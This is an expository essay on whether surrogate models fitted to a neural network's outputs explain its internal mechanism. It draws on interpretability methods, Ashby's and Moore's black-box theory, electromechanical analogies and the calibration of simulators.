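# Can a surrogate model that matches a neural network's outputs explain how the network works?

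## The question and the argument behind it

A surrogate model is a simpler system that people fit to reproduce the behaviour of a more complicated one and study in its place. Engineers build surrogates of slow computer simulations so that they can test many designs quickly. In machine learning, the complicated system is usually a neural network, and people build the surrogate because they cannot follow how the network works. For example, a bank might train a network to score loan applications, then fit a small decision tree to the network's scores and show the tree to an auditor who asks how the bank makes its decisions.

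Even if the tree reproduces nearly every score, it may not answer the auditor's question. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024), which compares explainable AI with older debates about scientific explanation, treats it as an open question why a surrogate serves as an explanation of the original model.

### Neural networks, and why the weights are not enough

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of small calculations. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, which passes through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. One common function replaces negative sums with zero. With this function, a neuron with weights 3 and −4 and no constant outputs 2 when it receives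 2 and 1, because 3 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 2. When it receives 1 and 1, the sum is −1, so it outputs 0. In symbols, a layer with weights W and constants b turns the incoming list x into σ(Wx + b), where σ is the nonlinear function.

The numbers that the neurons pass on are called the network's activations. The last layer's activations are the network's output, such as one score for "cat" and another for "dog". A training procedure sets the weights, rather than a person. It starts from random values and adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are good.

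Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Each layer updates these numbers by adding its output to them. Attention layers move information between token positions, and layers of ordinary neurons, called MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, process each position separately. The model uses the final state to score every possible next token.

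Anyone who has a neural network can read its every weight and activation. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, grant that this is a complete description of the computation, but add that nobody they know feels they grasp how it works. They trace the problem to how far the computation can be compressed into a shorter description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules in order of importance never loses. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for Go, and a network that plays Go well presumably carries the complexity of the game in its weights. A complete list of millions of weights is of little use to a human reader.

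Reading the network piece by piece does not help much either. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), each neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to perform many distinct functions. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), calls a neuron polysemantic if it responds strongly to several concepts that a person would see as unrelated. The survey gives superposition as a hypothesis for the cause, meaning that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons.

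Researchers have traced a fair number of small computations in neural networks since Lillicrap and Kording's paper. But they have yet to interpret large parts of the computation, even in the small models that OpenAI trained to be easy to interpret. This is why studying a simpler surrogate is appealing.

### What a surrogate has to reproduce

*Learning from learning machines* (2021) defines a surrogate as "a model of a model". This definition doesn't specify which facts about the network the surrogate has to get right, and surrogates differ a good deal in this respect.

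The most familiar surrogate models reproduce only the network's outputs. To build one, researchers run the network on a collection of inputs, record the outputs, and train a simple model to predict them. The simple model may be a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the input) or a linear model (a weighted sum of the input's features). It may cover all inputs or only those close to a particular input. LIME, a widely used method that Sawant and Krejčí (2026) describe in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, makes small changes to one input, records the network's outputs, and fits a linear model that holds only around that input. Distillation uses the same method to train a small "student" network on the outputs of a larger "teacher". These methods don't need access to the network's internals, so they work even on a model that a company offers only through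 an online interface.

Researchers who can see inside a network can fit a surrogate to its activations, layer by layer. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this for the MLP layers of language models. They trained substitutes, called transcoders, to take what those layers read and predict what they write to the residual stream. Only a few of a transcoder's units are active at a time, and people can often say what a given unit responds to. The researchers then replaced the original layers with the transcoders and studied the resulting replacement model as a proxy for the original.

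A surrogate can also learn how the network responds to interventions, in which an experimenter sets an internal quantity to a chosen value. *Causal Distillation for Language Models* (2021) trains a surrogate (the student) this way to match a network (the teacher). The experimenter runs the teacher on one sentence and records some of its activations, then runs it on a different sentence and overwrites the same activations with the recorded ones. The experimenter makes the matching swap in the student and trains the student to match the teacher's changed output. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) adapts the technique to estimate how the output would change if some concept in the input had been different.

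An example from outside neural networks shows that the choice matters in practice. *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators* (2023) fitted surrogates to a simulator of an epidemic. One surrogate, trained only on runs with varied starting conditions, predicted that a lockdown would temporarily increase infections. Another of the same design, trained on a wider range of interventions, correctly predicted that the lockdown would hold the disease back. A policymaker could not have foreseen the first surrogate's error from its record on ordinary runs.

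*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) puts all of these into one formula. Treat every fact that a surrogate might have to get right as a query q about the network. Let A(q) be the network's true answer, S(q) the surrogate's answer, and D a measure of the discrepancy between them. The surrogate's error is then

L = average of D(A(q), S(q)) over the chosen queries.

For a decision tree, the queries all have the form "what is the output for this input?" For a causally distilled student, they include "what would the output be if this activation had that value?" It follows from the formula that, if some surrogate answers every query exactly, removing queries can add surrogates to the set with a perfect score but cannot remove any. A test on outputs alone leaves out the second kind of query, so it may give a perfect score to surrogates that would get those queries wrong.

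### Two senses of "explain"

Someone who asks for an explanation of a network may want to predict what it will do, including on inputs nobody has tried. Or they may want to understand its mechanism, meaning the intermediate quantities it computes and how each one causes the next.

A small example from OpenAI's work shows both how a person can predict a model's output and how the model produces it. In the programming language Python, a piece of text must close with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. A person who has watched a competent model can predict that it will follow this rule. OpenAI's researchers studied how a model does this after forcing most of its weights to be zero. They found that it stores single and double marks in separate channels of the residual stream. Two neurons turn these into one signal for the presence of a quotation mark and another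 for its type, and an attention step then finds the earlier mark and copies its type to the end. This small part of the model still did the task when the researchers removed the rest, and the model failed when they deleted the part's few connections.

The prediction includes none of those steps, and it would also hold for a network that used different ones. For example, a network could count the double marks so far and close with a double mark whenever the count is odd. It would behave just like the copying network on programs where double marks always come in pairs. But after one stray double mark, such as an inch sign in a comment, it would close single-quoted text with a double mark, while the copying network would still close it correctly. Barez and colleagues make the general point that two models with identical input–output behaviour may compute in radically different ways, one robustly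 and the other by a brittle shortcut.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how far the two senses diverge in real language models. It examines when an open model can stand in for a closed one, so its surrogates are existing models rather than fitted ones. The researchers gave eleven models the same yes-or-no reading questions and recorded how strongly each model favoured "yes". They then deleted the sentences of each prompt one at a time and recorded how that preference changed. Across pairs of models, one model's preferences explained a median of 72% of the variance in the other's, while the effects of deleting sentences in one model explained a median of 45% of the variance in those effects in the other.

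So models that agree on an answer can rely on different parts of the text for it. But much of the agreement on answers arises because both models answer correctly. The gap narrows when Chlenski and colleagues compare only questions with the same correct answer, and it reverses for questions that both models get right. Knowing which sentences matter is also not enough to know the mechanism.

### The argument

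The case for reading a surrogate as an account of the network usually stays implicit. Written out, it runs:

1. The surrogate matches the network's outputs.
2. People understand the surrogate.
3. A model that matches its target supports inferences about the target.
4. Therefore, people who understand the surrogate know how the network works.

The term "target" comes from the study of analogue models, where researchers experiment on a source system to learn about a target system. Here the surrogate is the source and the network is the target.

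Two programs for sorting a list give a reason to doubt the argument. Bubble sort, as *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (2024) describes it, walks along the list, compares each pair of neighbours, swaps them if the larger comes first, and repeats until no swaps are needed. Merge sort, which *A bargain for mergesorts* (2024) analyses, cuts the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and merges the sorted halves. Given 7, 6, 2, 4, both return 2, 4, 6, 7, and they agree on every other list of numbers too. But bubble sort's first pass produces 6, 2, 4, 7. Merge sort never produces that arrangement, and after sorting the two halves it has the pairs 6, 7 and 2, 4.

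Suppose an investigator can see only merge sort's inputs and outputs, and uses bubble sort as its surrogate. The outputs match perfectly and bubble sort is easy to understand, but it doesn't explain how merge sort works. An investigator who relies on it will wrongly predict both merge sort's running time and the effect of tampering with it. Doubling the length of a long list roughly quadruples bubble sort's running time in typical cases, but only slightly more than doubles merge sort's. The programs also respond differently if someone swaps the 2 with the 4 at the stage just described. Bubble sort's later passes repair the damage, so it still returns 2, 4, 6, 7. Merge sort does not re-sort a finished half, so it returns 4, 2, 6, 7.

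Philosophers call this multiple realisability, meaning that many different implementations can serve one function. *How Downwards Causation Occurs in Digital Computers* (2019) uses sorting to illustrate it. The argument goes wrong because "inferences about the target" covers both outputs and mechanism. A perfect match in outputs justifies inferences about outputs, but the premises don't support the argument's conclusion, which is about mechanism.

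The example shows that the argument is invalid as it stands, but not that surrogates and networks usually differ inside. Matching outputs might still be good evidence of a shared mechanism if only a few mechanisms could do the task, or if similar training tended to produce similar mechanisms. The second possibility is the universality hypothesis, which Sawant and Krejčí describe as a fundamental premise of research on network internals. If true, it would support inferring a shared mechanism more strongly for a distilled student than for a decision tree, which is not a neural network.

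How much of the argument holds depends on several concepts that apply to different premises. One premise is that the surrogate matches the network. The ideal match is black-box isomorphism, in which two systems give corresponding outputs for corresponding inputs, whatever is inside them. The sorting programs meet this standard, but fitted surrogates mostly do not. A fitted surrogate's fidelity is the degree to which its outputs agree with the network's on a stated set of inputs.

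Making a surrogate match a network more closely can make it harder for people to understand. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers could not readily compress networks for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that people could not understand even the compressed versions in any meaningful sense. A decision tree that fits on a page may be too small to match such a network, and a surrogate large enough to match it may be about as opaque as the network itself.

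Calibration matters when we use an analogue's match with its target to draw inferences about the target. Calibrating an analogue means setting its scales and parameters against the target, so that a reading on the analogue can be converted into a claim about the target. Engineers know how to do this for many physical models. It is less obvious what the equivalent would be for a decision tree and a network, since a good fit to the network's outputs does not establish anything about its interior.

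A surrogate explains how a network works only if it has mechanistic faithfulness, meaning that it reaches its outputs by the same mechanism as the network. Even a surrogate that closely matches the network's internal activations may use a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues can add corrections to their replacement model for a single prompt so that its activations and outputs exactly match the original's, but they write that this "does not guarantee" the same mechanisms. They therefore perturb both models and compare the responses. Another concern is identifiability, which means that only one explanation fits the available evidence. Without it, a surrogate could pass every test so far while another surrogate with a different mechanism passes them too.

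A surrogate can also be used without concluding that it explains how the network works. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*. They draw on constructive empiricism, Bas van Fraassen's view that a scientific theory need only agree with what people can observe. They require a surrogate to match the network's outputs on every recorded observation, and they revise it whenever a new observation disagrees. They do not claim that its rules are the network's true reasoning. On this view, the loan auditor can use the tree to check how the network has treated past applicants, but is not justified in presenting the tree's questions as the network's own steps.

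## Black-box isomorphism, or equal outputs for equal inputs

Black-box isomorphism is the ideal form of the match in the argument's first premise. It has an exact definition, and engineers and philosophers worked out what can and cannot be inferred from it well before anyone fitted surrogates to neural networks. They called a system a black box if an investigator studies it only through its inputs and outputs.

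### The definition

Take two systems, S and T. Write S(i) for the output that S gives for the input i, and T(j) for the output that T gives for the input j. The systems are black-box isomorphic if there is a correspondence a that pairs each input of S with exactly one input of T, and a correspondence b that does the same for their outputs, with nothing left over on either side, such that for every input i of S

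b(S(i)) = T(a(i)).

Running S and then translating its output gives the same result as translating the input and then running T. Bubble sort and merge sort need no translation, because they return the same sorted list when given the same list.

The word "input" has to cover everything that affects the output. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) shows why with a 40 cm pendulum. When an experimenter releases it from 30° to one side, it is at 10° after a quarter of a second and at −24° a quarter of a second later. But when the experimenter releases it from rest at 10°, it is at 3° a quarter of a second later. The results differ because the pendulum was already moving when it reached 10° in the first run. Angle and speed together determine the next reading. So for a system with memory, an input is a starting state together with everything fed in since, and an output is the whole series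 of responses.

The correspondences also have to be chosen before the test. Suppose two classifiers each label 400 photographs "cat" and 600 "dog", but disagree about which are which. Someone who can pair the photographs freely could match the first classifier's cats with the second's cats, and dogs with dogs, which would satisfy the definition. This is hardly a problem for most surrogates, because they take the same input as the network and give the same kind of output. It matters more when the two systems are physically different, such as a spring and a circuit.

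### Ashby's machines and Bunge's theory

The definition descends from Ashby's account of isomorphic machines. An index to Ashby's journal at ashby.info lists entries on isomorphism in black boxes under 1953, three years before the textbook. In the book, Ashby describes a machine by a table that gives its next state for each input and each current state, where the states are ones that an observer can read off. Two of these tables are:

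| Machine M | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| input α | a | c | d | c |
| input β | b | a | d | c |

| Machine N | g | h | j | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| input δ | k | j | h | g |
| input ε | k | h | g | g |

The tables look unrelated, but N's turns into M's if we rename N's inputs δ and ε as β and α, and its states g, h, j and k as c, a, b and d. For example, N goes from j to g on input ε. After renaming, N goes from b to c on input α, as M does. Ashby calls two machines isomorphic if a one-to-one renaming like this turns one table into the other.

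Ashby also defines a looser relation, homomorphism, in which a complex machine behaves just like a simpler one to an observer who cannot tell some of the complex machine's states apart. Many surrogates could match a network only this loosely. If a loan network gives scores and a decision tree gives only "approve" or "reject", even the best possible tree matches the network only after someone sorts the scores into two classes, which discards any difference between two approved scores.

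In 1963 the philosopher Mario Bunge published a general theory of black boxes. It treats a box's output as a function of its entire input history, and its worked examples are a box that transmits its input perfectly, one that damps it and one that amplifies it. Because the theory leaves out what the box is made of, it applies equally to physical, biological and social systems. Bunge called it superficial for the same reason, and wanted it to show both the power and the limits of a purely external approach. He distinguished explanation from predicting a known system's output, which usually has a definite answer. Explanation requires finding what kind of system could have produced a given record of inputs and outputs, and there may be infinitely many answers.

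### Same behaviour, different structure

Isomorphism of internal structure is a stronger relation than black-box isomorphism, which concerns only inputs and outputs. A structural isomorphism pairs the parts of S with the parts of T, so that one part acts on another in S exactly when their partners do in T.

Ashby illustrates the gap with relays, which are switches worked by electromagnets, and cites Claude Shannon's result that indefinitely many relay networks can produce any given behaviour. Suppose a circuit should conduct only when two relays, X and Y, are both on. The obvious design has a contact that closes when X is on, followed by one that closes when Y is on. A second design also starts with X's contact, but then splits into two branches, one through Y's contact and one through an extra contact that opens when X is on. Whenever current can pass X's contact, the extra contact is open,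 so the circuit conducts only if Y is on too. The two designs therefore conduct in exactly the same cases, but they can behave differently if a part fails. The second design has a contact that the first lacks, and if that contact sticks shut, the circuit conducts whenever X is on.

One might hope to avoid the problem by observing every variable of the system instead of just a final output. Ashby has an example where even this does not settle the structure. In system A, two numbers x and y change at each step to

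new x = ½(x² + y²) + xy + y
new y = ½(x² + y²) + xy + x.

In system B, two numbers u and v change to

new u = −u
new v = v + v².

Systems A and B are isomorphic under the translation u = x − y, v = x + y, even though the two numbers in A affect each other and the two in B do not. If A starts at x = 2, y = 1, its next values are x = 5.5, y = 6.5. The translated start is u = 1, v = 3, and B's next values are u = −1, v = 12, which are the difference and sum of 5.5 and 6.5.

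So whether the system has two interacting quantities or two independent ones depends on which quantities the investigator treats as its variables. Ashby points out that this translation takes more than relabeling the variables, since someone would have to add a device that computes the sum and difference of x and y. How much computation a translation may do becomes important when researchers try to match a surrogate to a network's internals.

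### One oscillator and two circuits

The same is true of physical systems that engineers substitute for each other. In Ashby's example, an electrical circuit is adjusted to match a heavy wheel that is attached to a spring and turns in a trough of liquid. If the middle of each machine were covered, no sequence of inputs would let an observer tell them apart.

A simpler mechanical system will do for the numbers. A platform with a mass of 2 kg rests on a spring with a stiffness of 50 N/m, beside a damper that resists motion with a force of 4 newtons for each metre per second. If x is the platform's displacement from rest and F is the force someone applies to it, then Newton's second law gives

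2 × (acceleration) + 4 × (velocity) + 50x = F.

Now connect an inductor of 2 henries, a resistor of 4 ohms and a capacitor of 0.02 farads one after another and apply a voltage V. Let q be the charge on the capacitor, so that the current is the rate at which q changes. The inductor takes up 2 volts for each ampere per second of change in the current, the resistor takes up 4 volts per ampere, and the capacitor takes up q/0.02 = 50q volts. These add up to the applied voltage:

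2 × (rate of change of current) + 4 × (current) + 50q = V.

This is the same equation with different names, so it has the same solutions. Without damping, both systems would oscillate at the square root of 50/2, which is 5 radians per second. Suppose both start at rest, and an experimenter applies a steady 10 N to the platform and 10 V to the circuit. The platform's displacement in meters and the circuit's charge in coulombs both overshoot to about 0.305 after 0.64 seconds and eventually settle at 0.2.

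This translation, called the impedance analogy, goes back to James Clerk Maxwell in 1873. It pairs force with voltage and velocity with current. The mobility analogy, which Floyd Firestone proposed in the 1930s, instead pairs force with current and velocity with voltage. The same platform then corresponds to a different circuit, in which a capacitor of 2 farads, a resistor of 0.25 ohms and an inductor of 0.02 henries are connected side by side between the same two wires. A source feeds in a current I. If V is the voltage between the wires, the capacitor takes 2 amperes for each volt per second of change, the resistor takes V/0.25 = 4V, and the inductor takes 1/0.02 = 50 times the voltage accumulated over time. These three currents add up to I, which gives the platform's equation again. The natural frequency is 1/√(0.02 × 2), which is also 5 radians per second.

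| Platform | Series circuit (impedance analogy) | Parallel circuit (mobility analogy) |
|---|---|---|
| force | voltage | current |
| velocity | current | voltage |
| displacement | charge | voltage accumulated over time |
| mass, 2 kg | inductor, 2 H | capacitor, 2 F |
| damper, 4 N·s/m | resistor, 4 Ω | resistor, 0.25 Ω |
| spring, 50 N/m | capacitor, 0.02 F | inductor, 0.02 H |

The two analogies preserve different properties of the platform. Mechanical impedance is force per unit of velocity, and electrical impedance is voltage per unit of current. At 5 radians per second, the effects of the platform's mass and spring cancel, leaving only the damper's impedance of 4 N·s/m. The series circuit has an impedance of 4 ohms at that frequency, so the impedance analogy keeps the same numerical value. The parallel circuit has an impedance of 0.25 ohms, the reciprocal.

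The mobility analogy preserves the layout of the connections. In the mechanical system, the mass, spring and damper all move at the platform's speed, and the forces on them add up to the applied force. The parallel circuit has the same layout, since its three components have the same voltage across them and their currents add up. In the series circuit, the components are connected end to end, so they share one current and their voltages add up.

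Two circuits with different components and different wiring therefore match one mechanical system. LeCorbeiller and Yeung (1952) add a second mechanical system to make a set of four. Each member can be converted into another by electromechanical analogy or by duality, an exchange of roles that turns a series circuit into a parallel one. They recommend Firestone's analogy over the classical one. Both circuits predict the platform's motion perfectly, so predictive accuracy cannot be the reason for their preference.

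### What experiments from outside can settle

In the examples so far, the internals were visible. Moore (1956), in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, asked what an experimenter could find out about a machine without opening it. Moore's machines have a finite number of internal states. Each state has a fixed output, and the current state and input determine the next state.

For example, a parity machine reads a string of 0s and 1s, and after each input it outputs 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even. It has two states, "even" and "odd". An input of 1 switches the state, and an input of 0 leaves it unchanged. A four-state machine gives the same outputs by counting the 1s in a cycle, from state 0 to 1, 2, 3 and back to 0. It outputs 0 in states 0 and 2, and 1 in states 1 and 3. Given the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, both machines output 1, 0, 0, 1, but the parity machine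 passes through odd, even, even, odd, while the four-state machine passes through 1, 2, 2, 3.

An observer who sees only inputs and outputs cannot tell these machines apart. The parity machine's "even" state matches states 0 and 2 of the four-state machine, and its "odd" state matches states 1 and 3. The machines start in matching states (even and 0), matching states show the same output, and any input takes matching states to matching states, so the outputs never differ. Yet the four-state machine also stores whether the number of completed pairs of 1s is odd or even, which the parity machine does not.

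Behaviour does reveal a little about the inside. Dropping the states that a machine can never reach and merging those that no experiment can tell apart reduces the four-state machine to the parity machine. Any two machines with the same behaviour reduce to the same smallest machine, apart from the names of the states. An experimenter who knew the behaviour completely would know the smallest set of distinctions the box has to store and how inputs change them, but not how many more it stores or what arrangement of parts stores them.

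This merging procedure dates from work by Huffman and Moore in the 1950s. *Standard Automata Theory and Process Algebra* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Davide Sangiorgi on its similarity to later methods for bisimulation. In a bisimulation, two systems can match each other's moves step by step, as the paired states do here.

Complete knowledge of behaviour is itself hard to get. Moore proved that for any experiment on a machine, some machine with different behaviour would have given the same results. For example, a counter that works like the four-state machine until it reaches state 3, and then stays there, agrees with the parity machine on every string of up to three inputs. Four 1s in a row distinguish the two, because the parity machine then shows 0 and the stuck counter shows 1. But a counter that sticks at 999 agrees with the parity machine on every string of up to 999 inputs,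 and for a test of any length, there is a counter that sticks too late for the test to reveal the difference.

This changes if the experimenter knows that the box has at most n states. Suppose the experimenter wants to check whether it behaves like the parity machine. The states of both machines, at most n + 2 in all, can be sorted into two groups by the output they show. Each round then splits any group whose members go to different groups on the same input, which separates states that a test one input longer could distinguish. Once a round splits nothing, no later round will. The number of groups starts at two and can't exceed n + 2, so at most n rounds split anything. If the two machines' starting states are still in the same group after n rounds, the machines' outputs will never differ.

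The experimenter therefore needs to test only the strings of n inputs. For a box with at most four states, there are 16. The counter that sticks at 3 shows that shorter strings would not be enough. With a limit of 20 states, there are 1,048,576 strings, so the guarantee soon requires a very large number of tests.

It also requires restarting the box before each string, or having enough identical copies. Ashby notes that this is often impossible, as when the box is an enemy mine and an early test sets it off. A neural network with fixed weights avoids this problem because it can start afresh on every run. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts, so nobody can try them all.

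Even when it is practical to run all the tests, passing them guarantees only how the box behaves. A box with at most four states that passes all 16 tests will always behave like the parity machine, but it could be either the parity machine or the four-state one. Determining which it is requires further assumptions about how the box is built. Theorems that recover a neural network's weights from its outputs also require such assumptions.

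### Using a match

When two systems are black-box isomorphic, an experimenter can learn how one behaves by running the other, even if their parts differ. Ashby gives the example of an engineer who can't test a machine because it is too massive or doesn't exist yet, but can get the answer from a circuit or a differential equation. In 1929 Edward Norton used the theory of electrical filters to design the mechanical parts of a phonograph. An analogue can also run faster than its target, provided someone works out how to convert the times.

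Ashby warns that an isomorphism may hold only over a certain range of inputs, and experiments on the platform could easily miss where that range ends. Suppose a block stops the platform from moving more than 0.25 m. A steady push of 5 N takes it to a peak of about 0.15 m, and the series circuit predicts the whole motion correctly. At 10 N the circuit predicts a peak of 0.305 m, but the platform hits the block at 0.25 m. An experimenter who had compared the two systems only at 5 N and below would have seen a perfect match.

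The experimenter also cannot tell from matching outputs what will happen after a change to the inside. Without the spring, a platform pushed with a steady 10 N speeds up until the damper balances the force, at 2.5 m/s. Removing the corresponding inductor from the parallel circuit gives the right answer, because the 10 A then flows through the resistor and produces 2.5 V. In the series circuit the spring corresponds to the capacitor, but removing it breaks the circuit. No current flows, which would mean that the platform does not move. To get the right answer, the experimenter has to replace the capacitor with a wire, and the current then settles at 2.5 A.

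An engineer knows to do this because they have the equations of both systems and know which component stands for which term. They could not have learned this from the record of inputs and outputs, because both circuits fit it equally well. Someone who has fitted a decision tree to a network's outputs has only such a record. Even if the tree matched the network on every input, they could not tell from the match which change to the tree, if any, corresponds to deleting a particular neuron.

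## Calibration of analogue models

To study the platform through a circuit, an engineer needs more than a list of which component stands for which. The instruments on the circuit show coulombs, and the question is about metres. Calibration supplies the conversion. (In machine learning, the word usually means that a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right, which is a different matter.)

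Calibrating an analogue involves working out the scales for this conversion. It can also involve adjusting the analogue's parameters until it agrees with the target on known cases, and establishing that both systems obey the same law. It is easy to set the scales and parameters but only assume that the systems share a law, and most of the problems discussed in this section come from doing so.

### Converting the readings

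The series circuit described earlier had the same numerical values as the platform, so one coulomb stood for one metre and one second for one second. A circuit with different values can work just as well, such as one with an inductor of 2 millihenries, a resistor of 4 ohms and a capacitor of 20 microfarads. Its natural frequency is 1/√(0.002 × 0.00002) = 5,000 radians per second, compared with the platform's 5, so it goes through the same motion 1,000 times faster. One millisecond on the circuit stands for one second on the platform, one volt for one newton, and one millicoulomb for one metre. If the engineer applies 10 V, the charge peaks at about 0.305 millicoulombs after 0.64 milliseconds and settles at 0.2 millicoulombs, which match the platform's figures once the scales are applied.

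The scales work because the two systems have the same damping ratio, a pure number that measures how strongly damping suppresses an oscillation. For the platform it is 4/(2√(50 × 2)) = 0.2, and for the circuit it is (4/2) × √(0.00002/0.002) = 0.2. With an 8-ohm resistor, the circuit would have a damping ratio of 0.4 and would overshoot its final value by about 25% instead of 53%. No choice of scales could remove that difference.

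Shipbuilders rely on the same principle. *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation* (Bartha, 2022) recounts how predictions from model ships were unreliable until the nineteenth-century engineer William Froude found the right number to hold fixed, the Froude number. It equals v/√(lg), where v is the ship's speed, l is the length of its hull and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If a ship and its model have the same Froude number, the resistance from waves and eddies is proportional to the cube of the length. To learn about a 100 m ship travelling at 10 m/s, an engineer can tow a 4 m model at 2 m/s, since both have a Froude number of about 0.32. The ship is 25 times as long, so this resistance is 25³ = 15,625 times as large on the ship as on the model. The rule does not cover the friction of water along the hull, which engineers have to work out separately.

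In 1914 the physicist Edgar Buckingham stated the principle in general form. If the same equation relates certain dimensionless numbers in two systems, and these numbers have equal values in both, researchers can convert a measurement on one system into a value for the other. Bartha points out that this often works without detailed knowledge of the underlying physics, as long as researchers know which dimensionless numbers matter.

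### Tuning against known cases

Real components differ from their labels. If the capacitor is really 22 microfarads, 10 V will give a final charge of 0.22 millicoulombs, and the engineer will predict that the platform settles at 0.22 m. Someone who has already measured the platform under a 10 N push knows that it settles at 0.2 m, and can replace the capacitor or correct for the error.

Scientists do the same with computer simulations of physical systems. Wilkinson and Lanyon (2023), in *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models*, define calibration as estimating a simulator's unknown parameters from observations. The standard equation is

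observation = simulator(x, θ) + discrepancy(x) + noise.

Here x stands for the conditions the experimenter controls, such as the force on the platform, and θ for the unknown parameters, such as the stiffness of the spring. The noise is random error in the measurements. The discrepancy is the systematic error that remains even with the best value of θ, because the simulator leaves something out or models something incorrectly.

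*Inverting Imperfect Model* (2015), a set of lecture slides, credits Kennedy and O'Hagan with introducing the discrepancy term in 2001. They modelled it as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves. This lets an analyst estimate the shape of the error from the data without choosing a formula in advance.

Most simulators need a term for the mismatch that calibration cannot remove. According to *A Framework for the Bayesian Calibration of Complex and Data-Scarce Models* (2026), modellers very commonly choose a simple model over a more accurate complex one, and then no choice of parameters can remove all of the mismatch. People who fit a small decision tree to a large network also give up accuracy for simplicity.

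### A good fit with the wrong parameter

Ignoring the discrepancy can give a wrong value for θ even when the simulator fits well. Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and Anthony O'Hagan showed this in 2014 with an imaginary machine that turns effort into work. Without friction, the machine would deliver 0.65 units of work for each unit of effort. Friction reduces the output, and the loss grows with the effort, so an effort of x really produces

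0.65x/(1 + 0.05x).

The simulator leaves out friction and predicts θx, where θ is the machine's efficiency without friction. The true value of θ is 0.65, but *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022), which reuses the example, calculates a best-fitting value of 0.5658, which minimises the average squared error over efforts from 0.2 to 4.

| Effort | Real work | Simulator with θ = 0.65 (true) | Simulator with θ = 0.5658 (best fit) |
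|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.619 | 0.650 | 0.566 |
| 2 | 1.182 | 1.300 | 1.132 |
| 3 | 1.696 | 1.950 | 1.697 |
| 4 | 2.167 | 2.600 | 2.263 |

The best-fitting simulator is off by at most 0.1 in this range, while the simulator with the true efficiency is off by 0.43 at an effort of 4. Fitting has lowered θ to make up for the missing friction. More data would not correct the estimate, because averaging over many measurements removes the noise but not the effect of friction. The estimate would settle on 0.566, and an analyst who trusted the simulator would become increasingly confident in the wrong efficiency.

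Adding a discrepancy term to the fit helps only if the analyst knows something about the discrepancy. If θ is 0.65, the discrepancy must be −0.0325x²/(1 + 0.05x) to match the real machine. For any other value of θ, a different discrepancy curve matches it equally well. The data determine only the sum of the model's output and the discrepancy, so the estimate of θ depends on how the analyst assumes that sum is divided.

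*Physical Parameter Calibration* tries several assumptions about the total discrepancy, meaning the area under the discrepancy curve. Assuming that positive and negative errors cancel over the whole range of efforts gives an efficiency of 0.574 with noise-free data. Assuming that they cancel over efforts from 0.2 to 1, where friction matters less, improves the estimate to 0.628. The method returns the true efficiency of 0.65 if the analyst enters the true total, −0.6035, but an analyst who knew that total would already know how much work the machine loses to friction. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan's solution requires strong assumptions about the slope of the discrepancy, which are also hard to obtain.

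A discrepancy model can work well in favourable conditions. In a teaching example in *Posterior Geometry and Identifiability in Multi-Response Bayesian Calibration* (2026), fitting without a discrepancy term shifts the parameter to absorb the simulator's error, while fitting with one brings it close to the true value. The paper notes that the example's assumptions may be optimistic in practice. Wilkinson and Lanyon's rule of thumb is that a discrepancy term can correct a simulator's predictions, but correcting inferences about its parameters is much harder.

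Ocean simulators divide the ocean into a grid and cannot represent motion smaller than a grid cell. Goldstein and Rougier (2006), in *Reified Bayesian Modelling and Inference for Physical Systems*, report that the best value for the viscosity in such a simulator can be several orders of magnitude larger than the viscosity of water. The simulator's "viscosity" therefore no longer refers to the physical property of water. Goldstein and Rougier add that modellers often treat such values as just a way to get a good fit, yet use their knowledge of the real ocean to decide which values are plausible. These attitudes conflict, but if modellers gave up the second and treated the inputs as unrelated to the real quantities, it would be hard to see why anyone should trust the simulator's forecasts.

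The same thing can happen to the loan auditor's decision tree. Suppose the network's score rises smoothly with income. A decision tree can only split applicants at thresholds, so the fitting procedure will return one, perhaps at $40,000. That threshold may reproduce the network's scores better than any other, but it isn't an estimate of a threshold in the network, because the network doesn't have one.

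Two signs can reveal that a simulator is missing something. The first is that its remaining errors form a smooth pattern rather than random scatter, in which case *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a discrepancy term. In the machine example, the fitted simulator predicts too little work up to an effort of about 3 and too much beyond that. The second sign is that different parts of the data give incompatible estimates. Fitting the machine only on efforts from 0.2 to 1 gives an efficiency of 0.626, but fitting it only on efforts from 3 to 4 gives 0.552, so θ is not measuring a fixed property of the machine. Passing these checks does not establish that a simulator is correct. The four-state machine from the previous section matches the parity machine's outputs exactly but has the wrong number of states.

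### A law that covers both systems

An engineer who has checked the circuit against the platform at 5 N and 8 N will trust it at 7 N without testing it there. This is justified because springs, dampers and circuits obey known laws, which give the same equation for both systems. *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich, 2019) makes this point about a pendulum and a circuit. Physicists have access to pendulums, so they can confirm that a pendulum belongs to the same class of oscillators as the circuit.

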